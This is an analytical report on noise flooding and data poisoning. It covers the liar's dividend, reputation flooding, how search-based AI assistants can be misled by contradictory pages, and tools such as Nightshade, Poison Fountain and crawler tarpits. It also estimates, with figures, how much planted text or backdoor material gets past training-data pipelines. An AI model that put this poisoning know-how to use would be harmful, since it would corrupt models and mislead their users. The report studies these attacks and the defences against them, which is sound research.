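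*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a true report of an offensive remark by a now-inactive politician. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

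The first version raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations against written reports, and the second by 0.21. According to a summary from Brookings, a US research institute, 44 per cent of those in one experiment who had only read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read the denial. Support rose even among voters from the opposing party. Only one of four tests found any benefit against video.

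These results give the third premise partial support. In the last experiment, 44 per cent of participants who saw no reply believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36 and 35 per cent in the two groups that saw a reply. Earlier experiments, which used a less clear question, found no significant change in belief. The replies did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, although only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no reply trusted the media. Participants gave one politician the benefit of the doubt, which is much less than discounting a whole body of reports.

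The mention of misinformation may not have been what helped the politician. Schiff and colleagues also tested a plain denial without it, and the difference in effect was not statistically significant. In another experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain, though that gain was small to begin with.

None of the experiments included a flood. The politicians relied on a general awareness of fake news, while the client of a libel service could point to thousands of false posts about themselves. Those posts might make a denial more convincing, or they might make people wonder what the client was hiding. The finding on video may also be out of date, because the last experiments took place in November 2022 and convincing fake video has become much easier to make since then.

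### Changing the subject

Governments and companies can also bury a claim without making anyone doubt it, which is simpler. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied people whom the Chinese state directs to post online as if they were ordinary citizens. They extracted 43,757 posts from the leaked emails of the propaganda office in one district, Zhanggong. Most of the posts praised China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and they came in coordinated bursts, often around events that might lead to protests. Almost none argued about anything, although most journalists and scholars had assumed that these writers argued with the government's critics.

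King and colleagues estimate that the government produced about 448 million such posts in 2013. They started from the 30,215 posts that the archive contained for one year and multiplied by about five, because they had found five times as many accounts in the district as the archive listed. They then assumed that the rest of the province and the rest of China had about the same number of posts per internet user. The total could be very inaccurate if Zhanggong was unusual.

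About 212 million of the posts went to commercial sites, making up roughly one in 380 of the some 80 billion posts those sites carried a year. King and colleagues give one in 178, but that matches the full 448 million. At that share, the posts could bury a topic only if they arrived together at the right moment, as chaff had to be in the air while the bombers passed. King and colleagues infer from the timing and content that the purpose was distraction, but they could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone. Although their study is good evidence that a government chose to flood, it is therefore weak evidence that flooding worked.

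Reputation firms do something similar for private clients. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Reputation management* describes campaigns that spread favourable press releases, videos and search-optimised pages to hide negative information. All of the new material can be true. The criticism is still online, but on a page of search results that few people open. According to the Casebook, only people and organisations with financial power can afford these campaigns.

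Both methods avoid the weakest premise of reputational jamming, which is that readers will notice a contradiction and reason their way to doubt. With these methods, readers never reach the damaging claim, and the client's name appears beside praise rather than 73,000 insults. A rich client would have little reason to choose a libel service over a reputation firm.

### Victims and wrongdoers

If the only evidence against someone is an unsupported post, a flood that covers the accusation will lower a careful reader's suspicion by the same amount whether the person is innocent or guilty. In practice, innocent and guilty people seldom face the same evidence.

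A guilty person knows which accusation to obscure, and can spread versions of it with the wrong date or accomplice. The people threatened by the investigation into Bishop Gerardi's murder did much the same with their surplus of witnesses and stories. An innocent person would have to obscure accusations that their enemies haven't invented yet. They may be able to prove an accusation false, but flooding makes that proof less convincing, because it looks like one more claim in an unreliable record.

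The experimental evidence also covers only true accusations, since every politician in the study by Schiff and colleagues had made the remark attributed to them. Schiff and colleagues suggest that politicians who rebut actual deepfakes may find "no truth-teller's dividend either".

Guilty people, however, more often face evidence that doesn't depend on the public record, such as bank statements or sworn witnesses. A flood of posts doesn't directly weaken that evidence, but it may still delay the case. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence at the International Criminal Court, considers a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by alleging that someone cloned the voice. Even if the judges don't accept this, it can help the commander by delaying the case and forcing both sides into expensive disputes between experts.

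General doubt harms people who need others to believe them. Someone who has been slandered, or a wrongdoer, only needs readers to be unsure, but someone reporting an assault needs to convince them. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that such a person may have to hand over location records, biometric data or raw sensor recordings to show that their evidence is real. Flooding meant to protect one person's privacy could therefore lead others to give up some of theirs.

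One remedy is for cameras to attach a cryptographic signature to each recording, so anyone can check where it came from and whether it has been altered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts the liar's dividend at zero for signed recordings. But once most genuine recordings carry a signature, viewers will become more suspicious of those that don't, so a bystander's video of a beating, filmed on an old phone, would be easier to dismiss.

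### When the reader is an AI assistant

People increasingly learn about a stranger from an AI assistant's summary rather than from web pages. An assistant with web access typically runs a search, picks a few results and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer. A false page can therefore change the answer as soon as the search finds it, whereas influencing a model through its training data is slower and less certain.

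*AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wore a top hat, spoke Cantonese and liked sweets. The cat was invented, and nobody had written a true account of it, so the assistant had no conflicting accounts to resolve. Many private individuals are in nearly the same position, because so little about them is online that a handful of new pages could make up most of what a search returns.

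The cat example shows that an assistant can repeat a false claim that nothing contradicts. Reputational jamming depends on how an assistant handles many claims that contradict one another, which the example didn't test. In principle, a language model could do better than a hurried person, because it can compare all the pages it receives, identify conflicts between them and warn the user that none is reliable. If one of the pages announces an open campaign like Pluto's, the model could use it to explain the whole record.

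The search step makes an assistant less likely to see the full range of accusations in a flood. Suppose a flood consists of 1,000 pages about Maeve, with a hundred for each of ten accusations, and an assistant reads five pages before answering. If it chose the pages at random, they would almost never all make the same accusation. But a search engine looks for pages that match the question. If an employer asks whether Maeve has ever stolen from a workplace, the search will return pages about theft, and the assistant may read five that agree with one another. The flood therefore looks one-sided to anyone who asks about a particular accusation, even though it is balanced as a whole. This can also happen to a person using an ordinary search engine, but that person can see the list of results and open a few more.

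Researchers could easily run a fair test with an invented person. They could publish contradictory pages about that person, ask several assistants general and specific questions, and count how often each assistant reports the conflict, repeats a single claim or declines to answer. Until someone has done that, a person thinking of flooding their own record should expect that an assistant may repeat one of the false accusations as fact. A landlord or recruiter might then reject them without looking at the other pages, and would have no reason to tell them why.

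## Tools that feed false data to AI crawlers

False pages can mislead an assistant that searches the web, and they can also enter a model's training data through the crawlers that AI companies use to collect text and pictures. Some website owners and artists now prepare false material for these crawlers. Site owners usually try to keep crawlers out with robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it.

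AI crawlers send many site owners few visitors relative to the pages they fetch. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor that Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Crawlers can also slow a site down, and *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) reports that even well-behaved ones can disrupt a small organisation's server. Its test case, the Community Science Institute, publishes its data for anyone to use but has to block AI crawlers so that people can load the site.

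### Three aims

*AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE* (SugarRhi~, October 2026) listed tools that people could use to protect their work and poison AI training data "at the same time". The list included the image tool Nightshade and TrackMeNot, which only sends fake searches. Protecting one's work and poisoning a model are different aims, though, and a tool can achieve one without the other.

An artist who alters a picture to keep a style out of a model succeeds even if the developer discards the picture. Someone who wants to damage the model needs the developer to train on the picture. A site owner who wants to make crawling more expensive succeeds as soon as the crawler fetches a useless page, whether or not the developer keeps it.

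| Tool | What it does | Main aim | If the developer discards the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Alters a picture so that a model learns the wrong style | Protect the artist's work | Succeeds |
| Nightshade | Alters a picture so that a model links a word to the wrong thing | Deter unlicensed training by threatening damage | No damage, but the picture goes unused |
| Nepenthes, Iocaine, AI Labyrinth | Answer a crawler with endless linked pages | Raise the cost of crawling | Succeeds, since the crawler has already fetched the pages |
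| Poison Fountain | Supplies fluent text and code with deliberate errors | Damage the model | Fails |
| ShieldFont | Puts wrong words in the page's code and the right ones on the screen | Protect the writer's work | Succeeds |

Only the mazes and Poison Fountain are strictly noise flooding, because they add material. The other three tools alter the genuine material, so they are other forms of obfuscation.

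Nightshade is the hardest of these tools to classify. Its developers said its goal was "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training" on unlicensed data, as MediaNama (2024) reported, so that companies would find it easier to pay artists for a licence. But Shawn Shan, who led the work, told Keegan (2023) that a company taking the poisoned data would damage its model. The two statements are compatible, since the threat of damage is supposed to make companies pay, but Nightshade must be able to do harm to deter anyone.

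### Image cloaking

Image cloaking slightly changes a picture, in ways intended to be hard for people to see, to mislead models trained on it. Many image models first use a feature extractor to turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Two pictures that look the same to a person can produce quite different numbers. Cloaking software looks for a small change to the pixels that causes a large change in these numbers in a chosen direction.

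The software looks for a change δ to the pixels of the artist's picture x that brings F(x + δ) as close as possible to F(a), where F is the feature extractor and a is a picture of something else. It keeps δ below a visibility limit.

Glaze, released by a University of Chicago group in March 2023, makes small changes to an artist's pictures to protect their style from imitation. It is meant to hinder people at home who fine-tune an existing image model, or train it a little further, on a few pictures by one artist so that it can produce new ones in that style. Glaze's developers give the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but has the features of an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. Someone who fine-tunes a model on such portraits and asks for a charcoal drawing should get something quite different. The developers acknowledge that the changes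 are more visible on flat colours, that Glaze can't do much for a style the model already knows, such as Van Gogh's, and that it is not a permanent solution.

Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to affect a company's main model and therefore everyone who uses it. To attack the word "dog", the software alters accurately captioned photographs of dogs so that a model detects the features of cats in them. A person checking the data still sees a correctly captioned dog, but a model trained on it learns to connect the word with cats.

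An attack like this can work against a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures because the poisoned pictures only have to outweigh the clean pictures of their own subject. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that only a small share of the training pictures concern any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92 per cent of the nouns in the captions each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04 per cent of the collection.

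"Nightshade: Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models" tested the attack on four image generators. One was trained from scratch on a million pictures, and the other three were existing models updated with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to make most requests for the chosen subject come out wrong. The damage also spread to related words, so a model poisoned on "dog" had trouble with "puppy" and "husky". When 250 subjects were poisoned in Stable Diffusion XL, with 100 pictures for each, the model scored worse than an image generator from 2017, even on requests unrelated to those subjects.

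These results made Nightshade famous, but the figure of 100 pictures depends on the size of the training run. Shan and colleagues put "dog" at 0.1 per cent of pictures, so an update of 100,000 pictures would contain about 100 clean ones of dogs. The attacker therefore supplied roughly half of the new dog pictures. Even so, 100 poisoned pictures were enough to override what the model had learned from its much larger original training set. The attack on 250 subjects took 25,000 poisoned pictures, about a fifth of the update.

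A full training run would need far more poisoned pictures. In the model trained from scratch, the number needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures, and averaged 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to the subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, "dragon" and closely related words account for about 624,000 pictures, and 2 per cent of those is about 12,500. This extrapolates a long way from the experiment, but it suggests that a lone illustrator couldn't change what a large new model draws when someone asks for a dragon, though thousands of artists who chose the same target might.

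Shan and colleagues reported that making one poisoned picture took an average of 94 seconds on a high-end graphics card. The developer of a poisoned model might have to go back to an earlier version. For comparison, the researchers put the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion model at about $600,000.

### Removing the cloak

Shan and colleagues tried several ways of detecting Nightshade pictures. One method, which discarded pictures whose captions didn't seem to match, caught only 47 per cent of the poisoned pictures when set to discard 10 per cent of clean ones. They also argued that Nightshade would still help artists if developers could detect the poisoned pictures and drop them, because it would then work as a "do-not-train" filter. This assumes that developers can't remove Nightshade's changes and use the pictures anyway.

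In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested ways to remove the cloaks made by Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They did not test Nightshade. Their best method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the cloaked picture and then runs it through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in missing detail. Upscalers are trained on noisy pictures, so this one removed the added noise and most of the cloak with it. All the software they used was available before the protection tools came out.

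To measure how much protection remained, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 18 pictures from each of ten artists, half of them historical and half contemporary. Paid judges then compared images made from an artist's cloaked art with images made from the same artist's uncloaked art. They would prefer the image made from cloaked art half the time if the cloak had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. After noisy upscaling, they preferred it more than 40 per cent of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the work. A little protection survived, but probably not enough to stop anyone from selling imitations.

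Glaze protected art less well than its developers had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. Artists cannot control which fine-tuning program a forger uses. Hönig and colleagues used a standard one that differed slightly from the program in the original tests, and judges preferred 30 per cent of the resulting images to those produced from unprotected art. The researchers calculate that the original results imply at most 10 per cent.

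In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team had already objected that IMPRESS, a removal method, was evaluated using automated scores and did poorly with contemporary artists whose work the model had not already seen. Neither objection applies to noisy upscaling, which Hönig and colleagues tested with human judges. Its success rate was 43.5 per cent for contemporary artists and 42.2 per cent for historical ones.

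Glaze's developers replied to Hönig and colleagues, confirming that the method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2. They argued that the upscaler replaces much of the original picture with guesses, so a forger who removes more of the cloak also loses more of the style, especially in faces and textured art. This may well be true for some artists, since protection varied a lot between the ten in the study. However, the study's judges rated style and image quality separately, and the average results were similar for both. Hönig and colleagues used ordinary online workers as judges because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice losses that these workers missed, though customers might not.

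The two sides also disagree about whether weak protection is better than none. The Glaze team compares its work to spam filters and virus scanners, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and released version 2.1 to resist the new attack. Unlike a virus scanner update, which protects the same computer, a Glaze update can't change a picture that somebody has already copied. Hönig and colleagues also worry that artists who trust the tool will publish work they would otherwise have withheld. Artists who have to post a portfolio online anyway to find clients have much less to lose from using Glaze, apart from some visible marks on their pictures.

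*GLEAN* (2024), a later attack, trained a removal model on pictures protected by version 2.1 and reported promising results. Anyone can download the protection tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues used them in *LightShed* (2025) to make cloaked copies of pictures, then trained a network to recognise what the cloak adds. Peddinti and Saxena had exploited TrackMeNot in much the same way, by installing it and collecting its decoys. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed suppresses the picture's content and amplifies the cloak's regular pattern. LightShed then estimates the cloak and subtracts it.

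In tests, LightShed recognised 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. This is far better than the filters that Shan and colleagues tried, though even a tiny error rate would matter in a collection of billions. A specialised program may not be necessary. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that an ordinary image-editing model removed protections better than INSIGHT, a purpose-built method that learns from clean reference pictures.

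A company with billions of pictures may find it simplest to detect the few that are cloaked and drop them, in which case Nightshade does keep them out of the model. A forger who wants to copy a particular illustrator can't drop that illustrator's pictures, and so has every reason to remove the cloaks. Glaze is therefore weaker protection than Nightshade, because it was built to stop forgers.

The Chicago group still maintains Glaze. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2 and describes it as supporting newer graphics cards. The most recent update that the page describes as resisting an attack is version 2.1, released a year before LightShed.

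### Mazes for crawlers

A crawler queues the links it finds until it can fetch them, and on an ordinary site the queue eventually runs out. A crawler tarpit is software designed to waste the crawler's resources by serving it endless generated pages, each linking to more of them.

Nepenthes, which appeared in January 2025, generates its pages with a Markov chain. The program counts which words tend to follow which in a sample text, then writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. A few words in a row usually make sense, but a paragraph doesn't. Nepenthes also sends each page very slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Iocaine sits in front of a real website and intercepts requests that appear to come from unwanted crawlers. Its pages contain little more than titles, strings of words and links. Cloudflare has a similar tool called AI Labyrinth. *ShieldFont* (Posch, 2026) groups it with Nepenthes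 as a trap that keeps crawlers busy on generated pages.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much work a maze creates for a crawler. They ran an Iocaine maze on their own machine alongside a fixed site of real text whose pages were the same size and had the same number of links. The crawl of the fixed site ended after 395 requests. In the maze, each request turned up 4.37 new addresses on average, so the queue kept growing. The researchers stopped that crawl after 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still waiting.

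A crawler with no page limit would therefore stay in the maze indefinitely, but any sensible operator limits how many pages a crawler may take from one site. With a limit of 1,500 pages, a crawler would make 1,105 more requests in the maze than it did on the fixed site, which is trivial for a company that crawls much of the web. Zhang and colleagues counted requests but didn't measure their financial cost. They also didn't test Nepenthes's slow delivery, which might waste more of a crawler's time than the extra pages do. A crawler can reduce that loss by abandoning slow pages or fetching from many sites at once.

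Every page the maze sends out also uses the owner's server capacity. If crawlers are already overloading the server, a maze that attracts thousands more requests could make things worse, unless the crawlers leave the real pages alone while they are in it. Blocking crawlers reduces the load more directly. Logrip, for example, searches server logs for groups of IP addresses that behave mechanically and blocks them. A maze makes more sense for an owner who has spare capacity and wants to make crawling more expensive.

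Decoy pages can be much more effective against a program that is looking for something specific. *WebMaze* (2026) tested them on three AI-driven scanners that search websites for security holes. On one practice site, all three scanners reached every vulnerable page when the site was undefended and none when it had decoys. Like the German radar crews, these scanners were looking for particular targets, whereas a training crawler has no single target. A maze page replaces a useful one only if the crawler has a fixed budget, and even then the crawler can usually find similar text elsewhere.

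### Fluent errors and swapped words

Poison Fountain's developers want the crawler to keep what it collects. They write on the project's website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Participating site owners forward crawlers' requests to a central service, which generates new text or code each time.

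The output reads like ordinary documentation, news or code. One passage that Zhang and colleagues collected describes a baseball game delayed by bad weather. It names a real stadium, but one of the teams, the Fort Worth Astros, doesn't exist. A code sample records an empty value when it has data and tries to record the data when it has none. Its syntax is valid, so a syntax check doesn't detect the error.

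Three members of the research team checked 322 samples by hand. In 68 per cent of them, they found at least one defect that looked deliberate, such as broken logic, a made-up fact or a misused programming function. They found no defect in the other 32 per cent, so a model trained on those would be learning from sound text. The checkers agreed closely with one another, but the judgements of six language models given the same instructions matched theirs much less well. This suggests that a developer couldn't simply ask a model to remove the bad samples.

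ShieldFont, a free web font released in 2026, lets writers show people their real sentences while crawlers that copy the page's code get different ones. A browser displays text by matching the characters in the code to shapes in a font, and a font can contain rules that display a group of characters as a different shape. Designers normally use these rules to join letters neatly, but ShieldFont uses them to display whole words that differ from the ones in the code.

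TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) explains that the font replaces about a quarter of the words with others of the same grammatical type. In the makers' own tests, about one in ten passages that had passed a common quality filter still passed after the swap. That is a good result for a writer who wants to stay out of training data, but a disappointing one for someone who hopes to damage a model. The makers also found that 55.8 per cent of the altered passages no longer made their original factual claim; the rest presumably still did.

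A crawler can get around ShieldFont by taking a picture of the page and reading the words from it. Posch notes that this makes scraping significantly more expensive, so the font may achieve the second aim even where it fails at the first. The font also misleads search engines, which index the wrong words because they too read the code. Screen readers for blind people read the wrong words aloud, although a trial feature gives them the real text. One reader of Posch's article, who has poor eyesight and forces every page into a single clear font, complained that people like them see nonsense with no explanation.

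### Who uses the tools

Glaze and Nightshade are by far the most popular of these tools. Together they have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed team's website. This figure doesn't show how many cloaked pictures are online, since some people may download every update and others may never use the program.

Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for use of all these tools. They collected 931,640 posts from November 2022 to June 2026, from 21 communities devoted to the dispute over AI and four general ones. They found 3,312 posts about "anti-AI actions", which include proposing, recommending or seriously discussing a tool as well as using one. Of these, 151 (4.6 per cent) involved data poisoning, and the share was about 7 per cent in the 21 communities devoted to the dispute. Both figures exclude most posts about Nightshade, because the researchers counted them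 as image cloaking.

Nightshade appeared in 465 of the posts and Glaze in 446, compared with 64 for Poison Fountain, eight for Nepenthes, four for AI Labyrinth and three for Iocaine. Even in communities opposed to AI, most posts about cloaking, poisoning and tarpits only discussed the tools, while about 31 per cent recommended using them. Of 465 whole threads about nine tools, 57 included a claim that somebody had deployed one. The nine included Glaze and GPTZero, an AI-text detector, so very few people may have claimed to be running a tarpit or a poisoning feed.

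Poison Fountain has its own forum on Reddit. Its developer wrote 53.6 per cent of the posts whose author is known and 22.9 per cent of the comments. Between February and June 2026, the developer also announced 11 new versions of the generator. Each version changed what every participating site served, without any action by the site owners. The project therefore depends heavily on one person, but that person can supply false text to many sites.

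Blocking AI crawlers is clearly much more common than feeding them false data. More than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block them by July 2025, when the company began blocking them by default. The Reddit data may undercount tarpits, because people who deploy one may not announce it or may discuss it elsewhere. The data also ends before ShieldFont became widely known.

### Decoy or poison

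Under this report's definitions, a decoy becomes poison when someone places it in training data to change or damage the model. Suppose a site owner builds a maze of nonsense and lists it in robots.txt as off limits. Only crawlers that ignore robots.txt will collect the nonsense, and their operators may later train models on it.

These tools can also feed false data to crawlers that try to follow a site's rules, though an owner might say they harm only trespassers. When Zhang and colleagues inspected the public sites where the tools run, they found that the Nepenthes site's rules excluded crawlers only from its download folders, so crawlers that followed them could still enter the maze. Poison Fountain's server returned generated text for every address, including robots.txt, so crawlers that requested the rules got false data instead. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025)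 also found that compliance is selective, so crawlers don't divide neatly into those that follow the rules and those that don't.

Even with a clear warning, the false data may harm people other than the crawler's operator. The operator may pass the pages on to developers who never ignored the site owner's request, and any damage to a model would reach its users. The warning affects how much blame the owner deserves, which is part of the argument over whether flooding is justified, but it doesn't settle whether the page counts as poison.

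A better test is whether the tool works only if a model learns something false. The nonsense maze is a decoy by this test, because it works by taking up the crawler's time, even if a filter later discards the pages. If the owner fills the same maze with fluent code that contains hidden errors, the pages are poison, even behind the same warning. The errors don't take up any more of the crawler's time, and they can affect only a model that trains on them.

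The test is less clear when a crawler checks pages as it goes and leaves a site that serves gibberish. The owner then has a reason to make the maze's text fluent, which also makes it more likely to end up in training data. But the owner could use accurate text about something irrelevant, which should hold the crawler just as long without teaching a model anything false.

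## How much of the noise reaches training data

Text that a site serves to a crawler can drop out at several points before a developer trains on it. The inclusion probability is the chance that a piece of text placed on the web ends up in a finished training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, calculate it by multiplying three chances:

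P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured, if placed) × P(survives filtering, if captured)

P(placed) is the chance that somebody can put the text on a given page. P(captured) is the chance that a crawler saves the page and that extraction keeps the text instead of discarding it with the menus. P(survives filtering) is the chance that the page passes the filters and deduplication. If any of the three is very low, the text stays out, however high the others are. Site owners who run Poison Fountain control their own pages, so for them P(placed) is 1. For someone who wants to use other people's pages, getting the text placed can be the main obstacle.

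### Buying expired addresses

An earlier study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), describes a way to avoid most of the uncertainty. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought one of these domains could supply different pictures to everyone who later downloaded the dataset. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 pictures for LAION-400M.

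The researchers bought several domains and returned only error messages from them. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

After the problem was reported, the maintainers of six collections published a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Downloaders can now reject any picture that doesn't match its hash. This stops the attack but also discards many harmless pictures, because resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched.

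### Comments on other people's pages

Comment sections let strangers add text to a very large number of sites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would reach a training set. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in open training sets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced existing comments with invented questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, in saved copies of the pages, because posting on real sites could have harmed the sites or their users. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3, an open training set.

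The table follows 190,000 randomly chosen pages through these steps.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Quality score | 47.1% | 255 |

The last three rows multiply to about 5.5 per cent, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. Getting 250 documents into the training set would therefore take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because that many had been enough in an earlier experiment to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

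Most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so only about 6,500 comments would be posted. However, the 3.4 per cent figure is the share of pages that show comments, and many of those pages wouldn't accept one from a stranger. In a separate count from the same study, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with a comment system, or 23 per cent, let people post without an account. If the same proportion applied here, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03 per cent and the number of pages needed would rise to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would reduce the probability further, but saved copies of pages don't show how well these work. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could still reach the necessary scale, but they tested it only on copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, running on their own machines with the default settings.

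The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment of fewer than 40 words passes depends mostly on the rest of the page. A false comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a well-written article. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant.

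They also point out that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison overstates the threat because it assumes that somebody has commented on every page that shows comments, and because the 0.13 per cent is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of a finished training set.

### Adverts and rewritten pages

Advertisers can also put words on thousands of sites they don't own, but web crawls almost never capture those words. A saved page usually contains only an instruction to fetch an advert when somebody opens the page in a browser. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders, and none of the slots held a text advert.

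Some crawlers open pages as a browser would, so the researchers opened 10,000 pages this way and found no advertiser's words in the extracted text. About 76 per cent of the advertising slots loaded their content in a separate frame, which browser security rules prevent the surrounding page from reading. Another 5.6 per cent placed text directly in the page, but it was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code.

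After filtering, some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that contained several kinds of planted text. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived on 65.3 per cent of the pages, but random characters survived on only 1.2 per cent and word-for-word repeats of the preceding text on 1.0 per cent. When the planted text was a harmful answer with a nonsense word as its trigger, the answer survived 70 per cent of the time and the trigger only 6.7 per cent.

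Rewriting therefore removes strings that no ordinary writer would produce, including many backdoor triggers, but most fluent false claims survive and may even end up better written. This is partly by design. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to clean and rewrite web pages, and published its instructions. A rewrite must preserve every name, number and date in the original and add nothing new. These rules sensibly guard against the model making things up, but they would also preserve false details such as Poison Fountain's "Fort Worth Astros".

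### What happened to the tools' output

Graf and colleagues simulated placing text, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages generated by real tools. Starting from Reddit posts, they found eight public web addresses that people said were serving generated pages. Crawls from January to June 2026 had captured generated pages from three of the eight addresses.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
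|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The home-made tarpit served the same few pages under many addresses, so deduplication would remove most of its captures. The other two tarpits generated new content for nearly all their pages.

The tools' developers ran all three of these sites. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in the archive. The study therefore shows that crawlers collect this material, but not that the volunteers who pass on Poison Fountain's output have got any of it into the archive. However, 564 is an undercount even for the tools studied. The researchers found another 4,353 generated documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but excluded them because the Reddit posts didn't mention those sites.

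A page in Common Crawl still has to pass a developer's filters before it reaches training data. FineWeb, a large public training set, draws on Common Crawl up to June 2025, by which time the archive had captured 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two crawls, which had captured 36 of those pages. They found one maze page, which placed the Red Sox "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters passed 3.0 per cent of archived maze pages, so they would have expected to find about one. A single page can't confirm that rate, but it shows that a tarpit's output has reached a released training set.

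They also ran larger samples through reconstructions of the public pipelines behind FineWeb and two other training sets, C4 and DCLM-baseline. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the pipelines kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
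| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the three pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary web pages, partly because most of the ordinary pages weren't in English. DCLM-baseline's pipeline removed almost all of Poison Fountain's text, but it also removed almost all of the real documentation that the text imitates. Most of the removals came from one rule about the make-up of words, which removed an even larger share of the real documentation. A low survival rate therefore doesn't show that a pipeline detected the false statements.

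The pipelines removed most of the text from Nepenthes and Iocaine, but 69.1 per cent of the archived pages from the blogger's tarpit passed FineWeb's filters and 63.6 per cent passed C4's.

The pipelines failed most clearly on code. The pipeline for the code-writing model StarCoder2 kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of unfiltered code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Human checkers had found defects in 66.5 per cent of a sample of the poisoned code. Of the sampled files that the pipeline kept, 65.2 per cent were defective, so filtering made almost no difference to the defect rate.

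However, this result leaves out the first step, which is how the code gets into the pipeline. StarCoder2's developers took their training data from public code repositories rather than web pages, so the code that Poison Fountain serves to crawlers would reach that pipeline only if somebody uploaded it to a repository. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that uploads it automatically, but they did not track its output.

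### Form and truth

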